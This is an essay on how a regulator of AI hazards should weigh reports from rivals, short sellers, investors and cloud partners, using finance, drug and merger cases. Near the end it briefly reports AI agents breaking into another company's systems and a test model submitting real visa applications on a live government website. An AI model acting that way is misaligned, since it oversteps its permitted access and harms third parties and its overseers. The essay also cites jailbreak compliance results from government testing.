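### Cassava Sciences

The accusations against Cassava Sciences, a small American drug company, resemble an AI hazard report more closely than accusations of accounting fraud do. They concerned technical evidence that few outsiders could judge, and patients were in trials of the company's Alzheimer's drug, simufilam.

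In August 2021 Jordan Thomas, a lawyer who had helped to develop the SEC's whistleblower program, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to halt Cassava's drug trials. He acted for two scientists who had short positions in the company. He argued that images in the research behind the drug showed signs of manipulation, and he questioned data from an earlier clinical trial. Cassava denied the accusations, and its share price fell about 30% in a day.

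The FDA rejected the petition in February 2022. It said that a citizen petition was the wrong way to request an investigation, and that it wasn't deciding whether the accusations were true. A reader who saw only the word "denied" could easily have taken this for a verdict in Cassava's favour. A complaint sent through the wrong channel under the EU's AI Act could cause the same confusion. A regulator that rejects a report on procedural grounds should say that it hasn't judged the substance, and send the evidence to whoever can.

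Much of the disputed work came from the laboratory of Hoau-Yan Wang at the City University of New York. A university committee later found that Wang had failed to keep or provide original data, so it couldn't establish whether anyone had manipulated the images. Wang denied wrongdoing. In June 2024 federal prosecutors charged him with defrauding the government in research grant applications, but they dropped the case in 2025.

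In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the earlier trial. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. The SEC said that Wang had manipulated some of the results and that Cassava hadn't told investors that the full set of patients showed no measurable improvement in one type of memory. In November 2024 the first of the two final trials found that simufilam didn't slow the disease, and Cassava's shares lost more than 80% of their value in a day. The second trial also failed, in March 2025.

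The failed trials add little support to the accusation of manipulated data, because most experimental Alzheimer's drugs fail. If 95% of drugs based on honest early research fail, and all drugs based on manipulated research fail, then a failure is only about 1.05 times as likely when the research was manipulated. The SEC's settlement is stronger evidence because it concerned some of the data that the petition had questioned, though a company may settle without being guilty.

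The scientists' short positions were almost irrelevant, because anyone could inspect the published images and the clinical data existed whether or not the critics profited. Still, the SEC took three years to bring its case, and nearly 2,000 patients enrolled in the final trials. Demanding the original data in 2021 would have tested the petition much sooner.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left published stock recommendations as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four other counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts his profits at more than $21 million.

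One of its examples is a recommendation to buy. In November 2018 Left bought options that would gain value if shares in the chip maker Nvidia rose within three days. He then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia, and predicted that the share price, then about $144, would reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, when the price was about $150, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. His public target implied a gain of about 15%, but he sold after a rise of about 5%.

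Left could have believed that Nvidia was worth $165 and still taken a quick profit. Prosecutors argued that his statements misled investors about what he intended to do with his own shares. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* adds that he placed orders in advance to trade against his own recommendations and falsely presented himself as independent. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he concealed financial relationships with hedge funds.

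The case against Andrew Left didn't depend on proving that his reports were false, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026). Some of the companies he attacked later came under investigation for fraud. Fenwick considers this the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on the trading strategy instead of the truth of the research.

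Left had warned readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that "may" was misleading when he already knew he would. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters now says it intends to begin closing a substantial majority of its position, "possibly all", when it publishes a report. Block thinks the judge wrongly applied a rule about companies' own statements to an outside commentator.

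The conviction may not be final. Left intended to appeal after his sentencing, set for 31 August. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he also sought a mistrial because the jurors had used an outdated form and found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that wasn't part of the trial. The judge had dismissed that charge in May because prosecutors had brought it in the wrong state, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*.

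### Separating a sound report from manipulation

Closing a position quickly is only weak evidence that a short seller is a manipulator, because honest short sellers often do it too. Suppose 80% of short sellers with true accusations close most of their position within a day, compared with 90% of those with false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/90, or about 0.89, so a quick exit would lower the probability that an accusation is true from 50% to about 47%.

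Informants who misrepresent their trades show that they are willing to deceive, which should reduce a regulator's trust in any claim it can't check. An AI regulator could ask every informant to declare under oath what positions they hold, when they plan to close them, and who paid for or helped with the research. Brokerage records could prove such a declaration false.

Whether the accusation itself is true depends on different evidence. Investigators could examine Focus Media's sale of its subsidiary and Cassava's clinical data without trusting the people who pointed to them. Left's prediction about Nvidia was an opinion about a future price, so it gave them nothing comparable to examine. An accusation that an AI lab skipped a particular test resembles the claims about Focus Media and Cassava, while a warning that the lab is "reckless" is closer to Left's prediction.

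The two questions can have different answers, as they apparently did for some of Left's targets. If a short seller lies about a trade while reporting a dangerous model, the regulator should refer the lie to the SEC and still test the model.

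## How far should a rival's complaint be discounted?

Two American regulators have long experience of complaints from competitors, but it supports conflicting conclusions about how far to discount them. SEC staff dismissed repeated, correct warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud from a man who had first studied Madoff for a rival firm. The FDA has denied nearly all of the many petitions it has answered from drug makers questioning the safety of competitors' products.

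The complainants in both cases had commercial motives. But a drug maker could profit from a petition that failed, because the FDA took time to answer it. The man who reported Madoff had little to gain unless the SEC confirmed what he said.

### The warnings about Madoff

Harry Markopolos worked for Rampart Investment Management in Boston, where his supervisor assigned him "competitive research" on Madoff's strategy, according to Boston College's *Googled*. He sent versions of his complaint to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005.

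The March 2001 version survives as the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). In it, Markopolos disclosed facts that a hostile reader could use against him. Rampart had sold a similar product, and its marketing staff wanted him to reproduce Madoff's returns. He hoped to prove Madoff a fraud partly so that he could stop hearing about those returns, and he thought he deserved any reward on offer. He argued that the two firms weren't really competitors, but ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* reports that he later said he had begun looking at Madoff because he worked for a rival.

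He also wrote that he hadn't traded on the information and had no inside knowledge. He put what he had heard from Madoff's investors in a separate section and labelled it hearsay.

Madoff claimed to buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies and to limit his risk with options on a stock index. Markopolos tested this claim against figures that anyone could look up:

- Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months. The market fell in 26 of them.
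- In August 1998 the market lost 14.58%, and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. A portfolio made up mainly of shares should have lost money.
- On 2 May 2000 all the outstanding call options on the index covered about $8 billion of shares. Madoff was running at least $3 billion, and a document describing the strategy said that the options matched the value of the shares. He would have needed more than a third of all the contracts in existence, and other traders would have noticed.

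The figures showed that Madoff wasn't doing what he said, but not what he was doing instead. Markopolos allowed that Madoff might be extraordinarily lucky or talented, or might be making real profits in some undisclosed way, such as front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). The remaining possibility was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. By 2005 Markopolos had listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

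SEC staff were sceptical of the analyst who reported Madoff. In *RE*, an email to colleagues, Lamore (2005) wrote that the analyst's motives were "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud" and that he was on a fishing expedition. Another investigator had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009).

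Lamore's point about money was weaker than it looked. Markopolos explained in the same email chain that the SEC then paid rewards only for insider-trading cases, so his main accusation, a Ponzi scheme, would earn him nothing. He had added some wording in case Madoff turned out to be front-running, but he thought there was only a slight chance of that. If money had been driving his analysis, he would have argued for front-running.

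### The checks that the SEC didn't finish

The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, investigated the failure after Madoff confessed in December 2008. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints over 16 years and had never verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted the records of the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of US securities holdings. They got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
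- In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. Kotz's outside expert concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud.
- A financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. Nobody followed up.
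- During the investigation that Markopolos's 2005 complaint prompted, staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. He held none, and they took no further steps.

The last answer was what one would expect if Markopolos was right about the options. By then the staff had evidence from a source with no stake in the matter.

Suspicion of a rival explains only part of the failure. Kotz described inexperienced teams, narrow investigations, and two offices that were both examining Madoff and didn't know it until he told one of them. The SEC also mishandled warnings from a respected hedge fund manager and a former investor. Markopolos (2009), in *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, called Kotz's account accurate and blamed incompetence. Staff might still have missed the fraud if they had ignored Markopolos's motives, but their doubts about him gave them a reason to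 be satisfied with what they had. Lamore wrote that the talk of a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him, and that he felt much better after reading the informant's analysis and deciding it was wrong.

The unfinished investigations also did harm. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, and that the lack of findings reassured them. A regulator that takes up a rival's complaint and closes it without checking it properly may leave the public worse off than if it had ignored the complaint.

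### Safety petitions against generic drugs

A *citizen petition* is a request for the FDA to take an action, such as evaluating a drug's safety or effectiveness (Carrier and Wander, 2012, *Citizen Petitions*). Anyone can file one, but brand-name drug makers filed 68% of the petitions in that study, and 78% of those targeted generics, the cheaper copies that compete with a brand once its legal protection ends (FDAnews' *FDAAA's Citizen Petition Reforms Failing to Stem Generic-Halting Hijinks* summarises these findings). Petitioners typically ask for more tests or question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate as the original.

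Brand-name drug makers have a large financial incentive to petition against generics. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) puts the value of delaying a generic by a few months at hundreds of millions of dollars, and concludes that petitions have become a "key avenue" for causing such delays. Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year and a petition costs $1 million to prepare. A three-month delay would preserve up to $250 million in sales. Ignoring production costs, the petition is worth filing if it has a 0.4% chance of causing that delay, whether or not anything is wrong with the generic.

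The FDA denied 81% of petitions about generics between 2001 and 2010. For 2011 to 2015, *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* reports a denial rate of 92% overall and 98% for petitions filed within six months of when a patent or other exclusive right expired.

A denial doesn't prove the scientific concern was unfounded. The FDA may already be requiring the test a petitioner wants, or may reject a petition on procedural grounds, as it did with the one about Cassava. The share of unfounded petitions is therefore probably below 92%.

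The timing is harder to excuse. Some late petitions are innocent, because a company has little reason to study a generic drug until one is about to appear. But if lateness were always innocent, late petitions would do as well as others, and only 2% of them avoided denial, compared with 8% of all petitions. A regulator that knows nothing else about a complaint can therefore learn something from its date.

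Even this shows only that a late petition adds little to what the FDA already knew, not that the generic is safe.

### What section 505(q) requires

Congress responded in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the main US drug law. Under that section, the FDA may not delay a generic's approval because of a petition unless it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress first gave the agency 180 days to answer a petition and later cut that to 150. The FDA can dismiss a petition quickly only if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face, so a company with bad motives can avoid quick dismissal by including one scientific question that looks valid.

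The section also requires a certification under penalty of perjury. The petitioner must state:

- when the information behind the petition first became known to the party it represents
- who has paid, or will pay, for the petition
- that the petition includes representative unfavourable information known to the petitioner, and that the petitioner took reasonable steps to find it.

The date shows when a company has kept a safety concern to itself for two years and raised it a month before a competitor's launch. The statement about payment identifies the drug maker behind a petition filed in a law firm's name. The requirement to include unfavourable information bars a rival from running 20 batches of tests and sending only the worst results. An AI regulator could copy all three requirements almost word for word.

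But the certification didn't stop the petitions. Brand-name companies still filed most of them in the years that produced the 92% denial rate, when section 505(q) was already in force. A drug maker that truthfully discloses it paid for a petition still gains just as much from delay. Disclosure does help the regulator interpret a complaint. The rule against automatic delay reduces the incentive to file a bad one, but only to the extent that the FDA can keep approvals moving while it reviews the science.

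Misuse of complaints has also proved difficult to punish afterwards. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that the company had used 43 submissions to the FDA and three lawsuits to protect one antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case because the alleged conduct had ended years earlier, and they never decided whether the petitions were a sham.

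The release of a new AI model is the equivalent of a generic drug's approval. If a complaint automatically delayed a release, rivals would have a strong incentive to file one the week before. The regulator should be able to delay a release when its own assessment supports doing so, but not just because it has received a complaint.

### Who loses from a merger?

When two companies in the same market want to merge, competition authorities hear complaints from rivals with a stake in the outcome. The authorities want to know whether the merger would harm consumers, for example by raising prices, but rivals' interests often conflict with consumers'. Rivals gain if the merged company raises its prices, because they can raise theirs too, and lose if it becomes more efficient and cuts prices. A rival's opposition may therefore be a sign that the merger would help consumers. The exception is a merger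 that would let the new company cut rivals off from a supply they need, which could hurt both rivals and consumers.

Customers of the merging companies are usually more reliable than rivals, since they would pay the higher prices, but they aren't always reliable. Heyer (2006), in *Predicting the Competitive Effects of Mergers by Listening to Customers*, gives the example of a merger between steel producers that raises the price of steel. All carmakers pay more, but one that uses less steel than its competitors may win enough business from them to profit overall. It would then support the merger even though car buyers lose.

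Heyer, an economist at the Justice Department, separates what customers know from what they want. Customers can say what a product does, which sellers compete for their business, and when past events occurred that would show how the market reacts. Investigators can then look for documents and data to check these claims. A customer's opinion on whether to block a merger is less useful, because it mixes information with self-interest.

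The Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) shows how often the agency acted when customers complained. FTC staff examined 236 markets from merger investigations between 1996 and 2011 and recorded a "strong" complaint when customers raised a credible concern that the merger would significantly harm competition. The table gives the share of markets in which the FTC sought to block or change the merger, or the companies abandoned it after a full investigation.

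| Significant competitors before and after the merger | With strong customer complaints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 53 of 54 (98%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| 3 to 2 | 40 of 41 (98%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| 4 to 3 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 5 to 4, or more competitors | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 47 (13%) |
| **All markets** | **111 of 114 (97%)** | **53 of 122 (43%)** |

Strong complaints were present in 68% of the markets where the FTC acted and 4% of those where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 16. Part of that difference arises because customers complain more when a merger leaves them with few alternatives. Among mergers that reduced four competitors to three, the ratio is about 9. Coate and Ulrick found, in data from 1996 to 2003, that both market structure and verified customer complaints affected enforcement.

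These ratios would be far too high for a new complaint, because FTC staff had already judged whether the customers were credible and had grouped weak complaints with no complaints. The outcome is also the FTC's own decision, which the complaints influenced, so it doesn't prove that the merger would have raised prices. The figures show that an agency can give great weight to interested witnesses once it has tested what they say.

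The FTC published no similar table for rivals. In AI, the closest equivalent to the customer is the downstream provider, which suffers directly if the model it has bought is unsafe. But a provider that relies less on the model than its competitors do might, like Heyer's carmaker, welcome a restriction that hurts them more.

### Dan O'Dowd's campaign against Tesla

Dan O'Dowd runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems and development tools to carmakers and other industries. In 2021 he founded the Dawn Project, a campaign group whose main target has been Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. Green Hills doesn't sell a self-driving system, so it doesn't compete directly with Tesla, but it would benefit if carmakers worried more about the safety of their software.

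The group began by counting driving errors in videos that Tesla owners had posted online. In a newspaper advertisement in January 2022, it claimed that millions of people would die every day if the software drove every car. In August 2022 it published a test in which a Tesla travelling at about 25 miles per hour hit a stationary, child-sized mannequin in each of three runs.

Tesla demanded that the group take the videos down, saying they misrepresented its technology. Other critics, citing the footage, argued that the driver might not have switched the system on or might have been pressing the accelerator. The group released more footage and a sworn statement from the driver. Some Tesla owners then filmed their own tests, in which the car stopped.

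The conflicting videos could all have been genuine. If a car hit the mannequin in half of all runs and each tester made three runs, one tester in eight would record three collisions and one in eight would record three stops. To learn how often the car failed, a regulator would have needed many runs under fixed conditions, and the car's data to show whether the system was on and which pedals the driver was pressing.

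The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, based its conclusions on crash reports and its own analysis. It found that Full Self-Driving could behave dangerously at intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane or rolling through a stop sign. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility, one of which had killed a pedestrian, and a year later it opened another into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

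NHTSA's work supports O'Dowd's general claim that the software had dangerous faults. It didn't establish that the car fails to stop for children in clear daylight, which the mannequin test was meant to show. His prediction of millions of deaths a day was extrapolated from a few videos and assumed that no driver would ever intervene. As with the report on Focus Media, the claims deserved very different weight, even though they all came from the same person with the same commercial interest.

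### Accusations between AI companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing before release. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

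Competitors had been making this accusation for some time. In June 2025 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said Anthropic's Dario Amodei liked to spread fear about AI as a marketing tactic. Mistral publishes many of its models for anyone to download, and strict testing rules could be expensive for it, so Mensch had a financial interest too.

Even a true claim about a lab's motive is very little evidence about the hazard. If the lab would have issued its warning regardless of the facts, the regulator should ignore the warning and return to the base rate, not conclude that the models are safe.

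Missing evidence is a better reason to doubt a complaint than rivalry is, for example when a developer with a skilled testing team reports a dangerous fault in a competitor's public model but sends no test results.

A company that warns about its own products may still be acting in its own interest. Suppose a new testing rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A small developer leaves the market, and a large one gains customers worth $80 million a year in profit. The large developer comes out $30 million a year ahead under a rule that applies to its own models, much as Heyer's carmaker gained from expensive steel. A regulator should check how a proposed remedy would affect each company before treating a lab's warning about its own models as a costly signal. This doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is insincere. Anthropic's earlier calls for regulation are some evidence that the public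 offering didn't prompt its position, though it already had competitors when it made them.

The labs' warnings about Chinese models raise the same problem more sharply. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial advantage. The timing is a reason for suspicion, as it was with the drug petitions. But the Chinese models have also become more capable, which would make a sincere warning more likely too.

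Fortunately, some of these warnings contain claims that others can test. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. It added that models trained this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The accusation and the reply that it invites break down into separate claims:

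| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The accounts existed and made the exchanges | Anthropic's logs, which a regulator could inspect |
| The three developers controlled the accounts | Payment and network records, some of them probably outside the regulator's reach |
| The resulting models lack safeguards | Tests by anyone who downloads the models |
| Anthropic made the accusation to protect its sales | Internal documents, if there are any; otherwise only inference |

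The claim about safeguards matters most to public safety and is the easiest to check. Regulators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw the version they have downloaded. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one of DeepSeek's models had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The center belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but critics can repeat its tests. The center tested an earlier model, so its result supports the general warning about weak safeguards but not Anthropic's explanation for them.

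Other claims have been harder to use. In February 2025 Amodei said a DeepSeek model had performed worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out information useful for biological weapons. He didn't say which model Anthropic had tested or describe the test in detail. A regulator that received such a claim should ask for the model version, the prompts and the complete results before deciding how much to discount it because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

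Companies also play down some hazards, sometimes while emphasizing others. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing safety problems, such as the military use of AI. A lab that warns loudly about future superintelligence may say much less about last month's security breach. Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to call fears about open weights exaggerated.

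A regulator should discount a developer's reassurance as it would a rival's accusation. Suppose a developer would call a hazard overblown in 90% of cases where it is real and 95% of cases where it isn't. Its statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, and would lower a 20% probability that the hazard is real to about 19%.

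## What does it mean when investors and cloud partners say nothing?

A company that owns part of an AI developer, or rents it computers, has a reason to keep quiet about a hazard, unlike rivals and short sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate it.

A long-term owner also has a reason to act, because a disaster would cost it more than an early repair. But it can get the repair without publicity by warning the developer privately. A regulator that hears nothing can't tell whether the owner gave a private warning, noticed no hazard, or noticed one and hoped it would go away.

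### What the cloud companies stand to lose

Anthropic's listing showed how closely it is tied to its cloud partners. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Shortly before, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the offering and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). An earlier contract capped Amazon's stake at 12% (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026), so the cap and the projection may count shares differently.

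Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June and had made another $15 billion available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. At that price, a 14.7% stake is worth about $142 billion, and Amazon would lose about $1.4 billion for every 1% that a hazard report took off Anthropic's value.

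The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's filing described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

However, they have little formal control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration for the offering, says that "strategic business partners" mainly hold shares that normally carry no votes. A cloud partner worried about a hazard would have to rely on persuasion or its contracts. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If a hazard drove customers away, Google might be able to withhold money without telling anyone why.

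Less is public about OpenAI, which announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its own registration, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the company and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later investment has probably diluted Microsoft's share.

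### What a cloud provider may tell a regulator

A cloud provider may not be free to report a hazard. Hosting contracts usually require each side to keep the other's information confidential unless the law compels disclosure. A voluntary tip falls outside that exception, so the lab could sue. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause if doing so would hide a crime or a serious danger, but many AI hazards don't involve breaking the law.

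Privacy law also limits what cloud partners can report. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer storage or computing to the public from volunteering the contents of customers' files to anyone, or customer records to the government. The Act lets them give those records to a private party, such as a journalist, though their contracts may forbid it.

The Act allows a provider to disclose information to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, and to make disclosures needed to protect its own rights or property. A host could therefore report that a lab's agent was attacking its machines. Neither exception would clearly apply if the host noticed only that a lab was training a much larger model than it had announced. It is also uncertain how the Act treats a data centre built for a single lab.

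European data-protection law lets a host handle personal data only on its customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. This rule matters less for figures on computing use, which often contain no personal data, than for conversations with a chatbot.

Cloud companies also promise not to look at what their customers store and run, and they design their systems accordingly, so they may have nothing to report.

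A regulator that can legally demand information can remove many of these obstacles by doing so, though it may need a warrant for the contents of files. A formal demand also gives the cloud company a good answer if the lab accuses it of disclosing information. Without a demand, one of its engineers who reports a hazard may have better legal protection than the company does.

### Companies that leave incidents out of their filings

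Listed companies must tell investors about important risks, but their filings rarely mention serious AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) starts with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports. It links 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies, mostly as developers or users of the AI system. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238. The paper then searches each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

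| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm. The incidents companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes.

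The count of four is fairly reliable, because the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. The group of three is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three differently.

The study doesn't show that companies hid anything. News reports had already covered the incidents, and companies could have discussed them on earnings calls or their websites, neither of which the researchers searched. The researchers also didn't judge whether the incidents were important enough to require disclosure. The study doesn't measure whether investors and cloud partners stayed silent, because it examined what companies said about incidents that mostly involved their own systems. It also excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

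A regulator can infer little from a clean filing. If 97.7% of incidents leave no specific trace, finding no trace lowers the probability of an incident only from, say, 20% to about 19.6%. That figure assumes that incidents the press never hears about are as likely to appear in filings as those it covers, which is uncertain.

Companies may also describe the same danger differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Its chief executive had warned the public about dangerous models a month earlier. A regulator should compare what a lab tells investors with what it tells officials.

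### When an inspection gives the informant away

If a regulator inspects only after a tip, a developer that is inspected knows somebody reported it. When only a few companies could have known about the hazard, the developer can punish the most likely source.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014; revised as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, 2019) models how a wrongdoer can use threats to silence an informant. The regulator first commits to how often it will inspect with and without a tip. The wrongdoer then threatens to punish the informant if an inspection happens. If inspections follow only tips, a threat that silences the informant also prevents an inspection, so the wrongdoer never has to carry it out. The regulator must therefore sometimes inspect when nobody has complained.

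Suppose a regulator receives tips about 20% of developers in a given period, and inspects 40% of those developers and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 developers, it inspects 8 of the 20 with a tip and 8 of the 80 without one, so only half of the inspected developers were the subject of a tip.

This also makes threats expensive. Say an inspection would cost a guilty lab $50 million. If its cloud host reports it, the lab faces a 40% chance of inspection, an expected cost of $20 million. If the lab silences the host by threatening to leave, the chance falls to 10%, but the lab must leave if it is inspected anyway, or nobody will believe its next threat. If leaving would cost $100 million, the threat's expected cost is 10% of $150 million, or $15 million. That is less than $20 million, so the threat is worth making. If leaving would cost $200 million, the expected cost rises to $25 million, and the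 lab does better to let the host report.

Leaving Amazon would be expensive for a lab that depends on its computers, so Amazon already has some protection. A small downstream provider is much more exposed, because the lab can cut off its access and lose almost nothing.

The protection slows the regulator's response. In the example, it leaves 12 of the 20 tips uninspected. If the regulator draws again each month, it takes 2.5 draws on average to select a given tip, and about 22% of tips are still uninspected after three. The regulator could instead inspect after every tip and raise the other rate in proportion, but that would take many more inspections.

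| Per 100 developers, 20 with a tip | Tips only | 40% with a tip, 10% without | 100% with a tip, 25% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections after a tip | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Inspections without a tip | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Total inspections | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Chance that an inspection followed a tip | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The "tips only" column is also too optimistic, because it assumes that informants would keep reporting. When a hazard is urgent, a regulator can't rely on getting a tip, so it should pay for the extra inspections. It should also ask similar questions at every inspection, because if inspectors begin by asking about traffic from one data centre, the lab will know who tipped them off.

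A British example suggests that routine inspections encourage reports. Until about 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel examined company accounts only after complaints, and it received an average of four a year. It then began checking between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. An inquiry no longer implied that someone had complained, so a company's auditor could complain with less risk of being identified. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, partly because European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

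Their model also allows for malicious informants, who gain when an honest company is inspected. These informants get the same protection as a frightened supplier.

One of its results is that, under a single fixed inspection policy, any number of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing. So if a regulator receives no complaints, the developers may be honest, or witnesses may be too frightened to report them.

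A regulator can learn more by raising its inspection rates for developers with and without complaints in proportion, say from 40% and 10% to 80% and 20%. An inspection then reveals as much as before about whether anyone complained, so in the model complaints change only if developers' conduct does. If the share of developers with a complaint falls from 20% to 12%, at least 8% of developers must have stopped breaking the rules. This inference works for large populations, such as thousands of local officials, but with only a handful of leading AI labs, one change of mind could produce the whole effect.

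### How much silence and admissions are worth

Silence is good evidence of safety only if the informant would probably have noticed the hazard and reported it. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in summer 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Some of these incidents had gone unreported because nobody had looked for them.

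The invented figures below start from a 20% probability that a hazard is real. A cloud partner that loses money by reporting almost never raises a false alarm, but it also fails to report most real hazards. Under a legal duty to report, it discloses more real hazards but also raises more false alarms.

| Cloud partner | Notices a real hazard | Reports what it notices | Reports when there is no hazard | Probability after silence | Probability after a report |
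|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses by reporting, no duty | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 88% |
| Must report | 30% | 80% | 5% | 17% | 55% |
| Must monitor and report | 90% | 80% | 5% | 7% | 78% |

If an investor or cloud partner has no duty to look for hazards or report them, its silence is almost no reassurance, but a report from it is rare and strong evidence of a hazard. A duty to report makes its silence only slightly more reassuring unless it must also look for hazards.

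American courts have a similar rule for *statements against interest*. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but may admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging parts of a statement, because a confession doesn't make the excuses that come with it more credible.

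Anthropic made such an admission in October 2026, the month it filed for its share offering. It told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, Hoefer reports. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The admission could have worried investors, so a regulator has good reason to believe the applications happened. The regulator has less reason to rely on any reassurance from Anthropic about the cause or the chance of a repeat.

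Other interests could explain part of the admission. The State Department might have found the applications in its own records, and investors could have sued if they had learned of a hidden incident after buying shares. The episode was also fairly easy to admit, since the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure can't be a reason, because it came after the admission.

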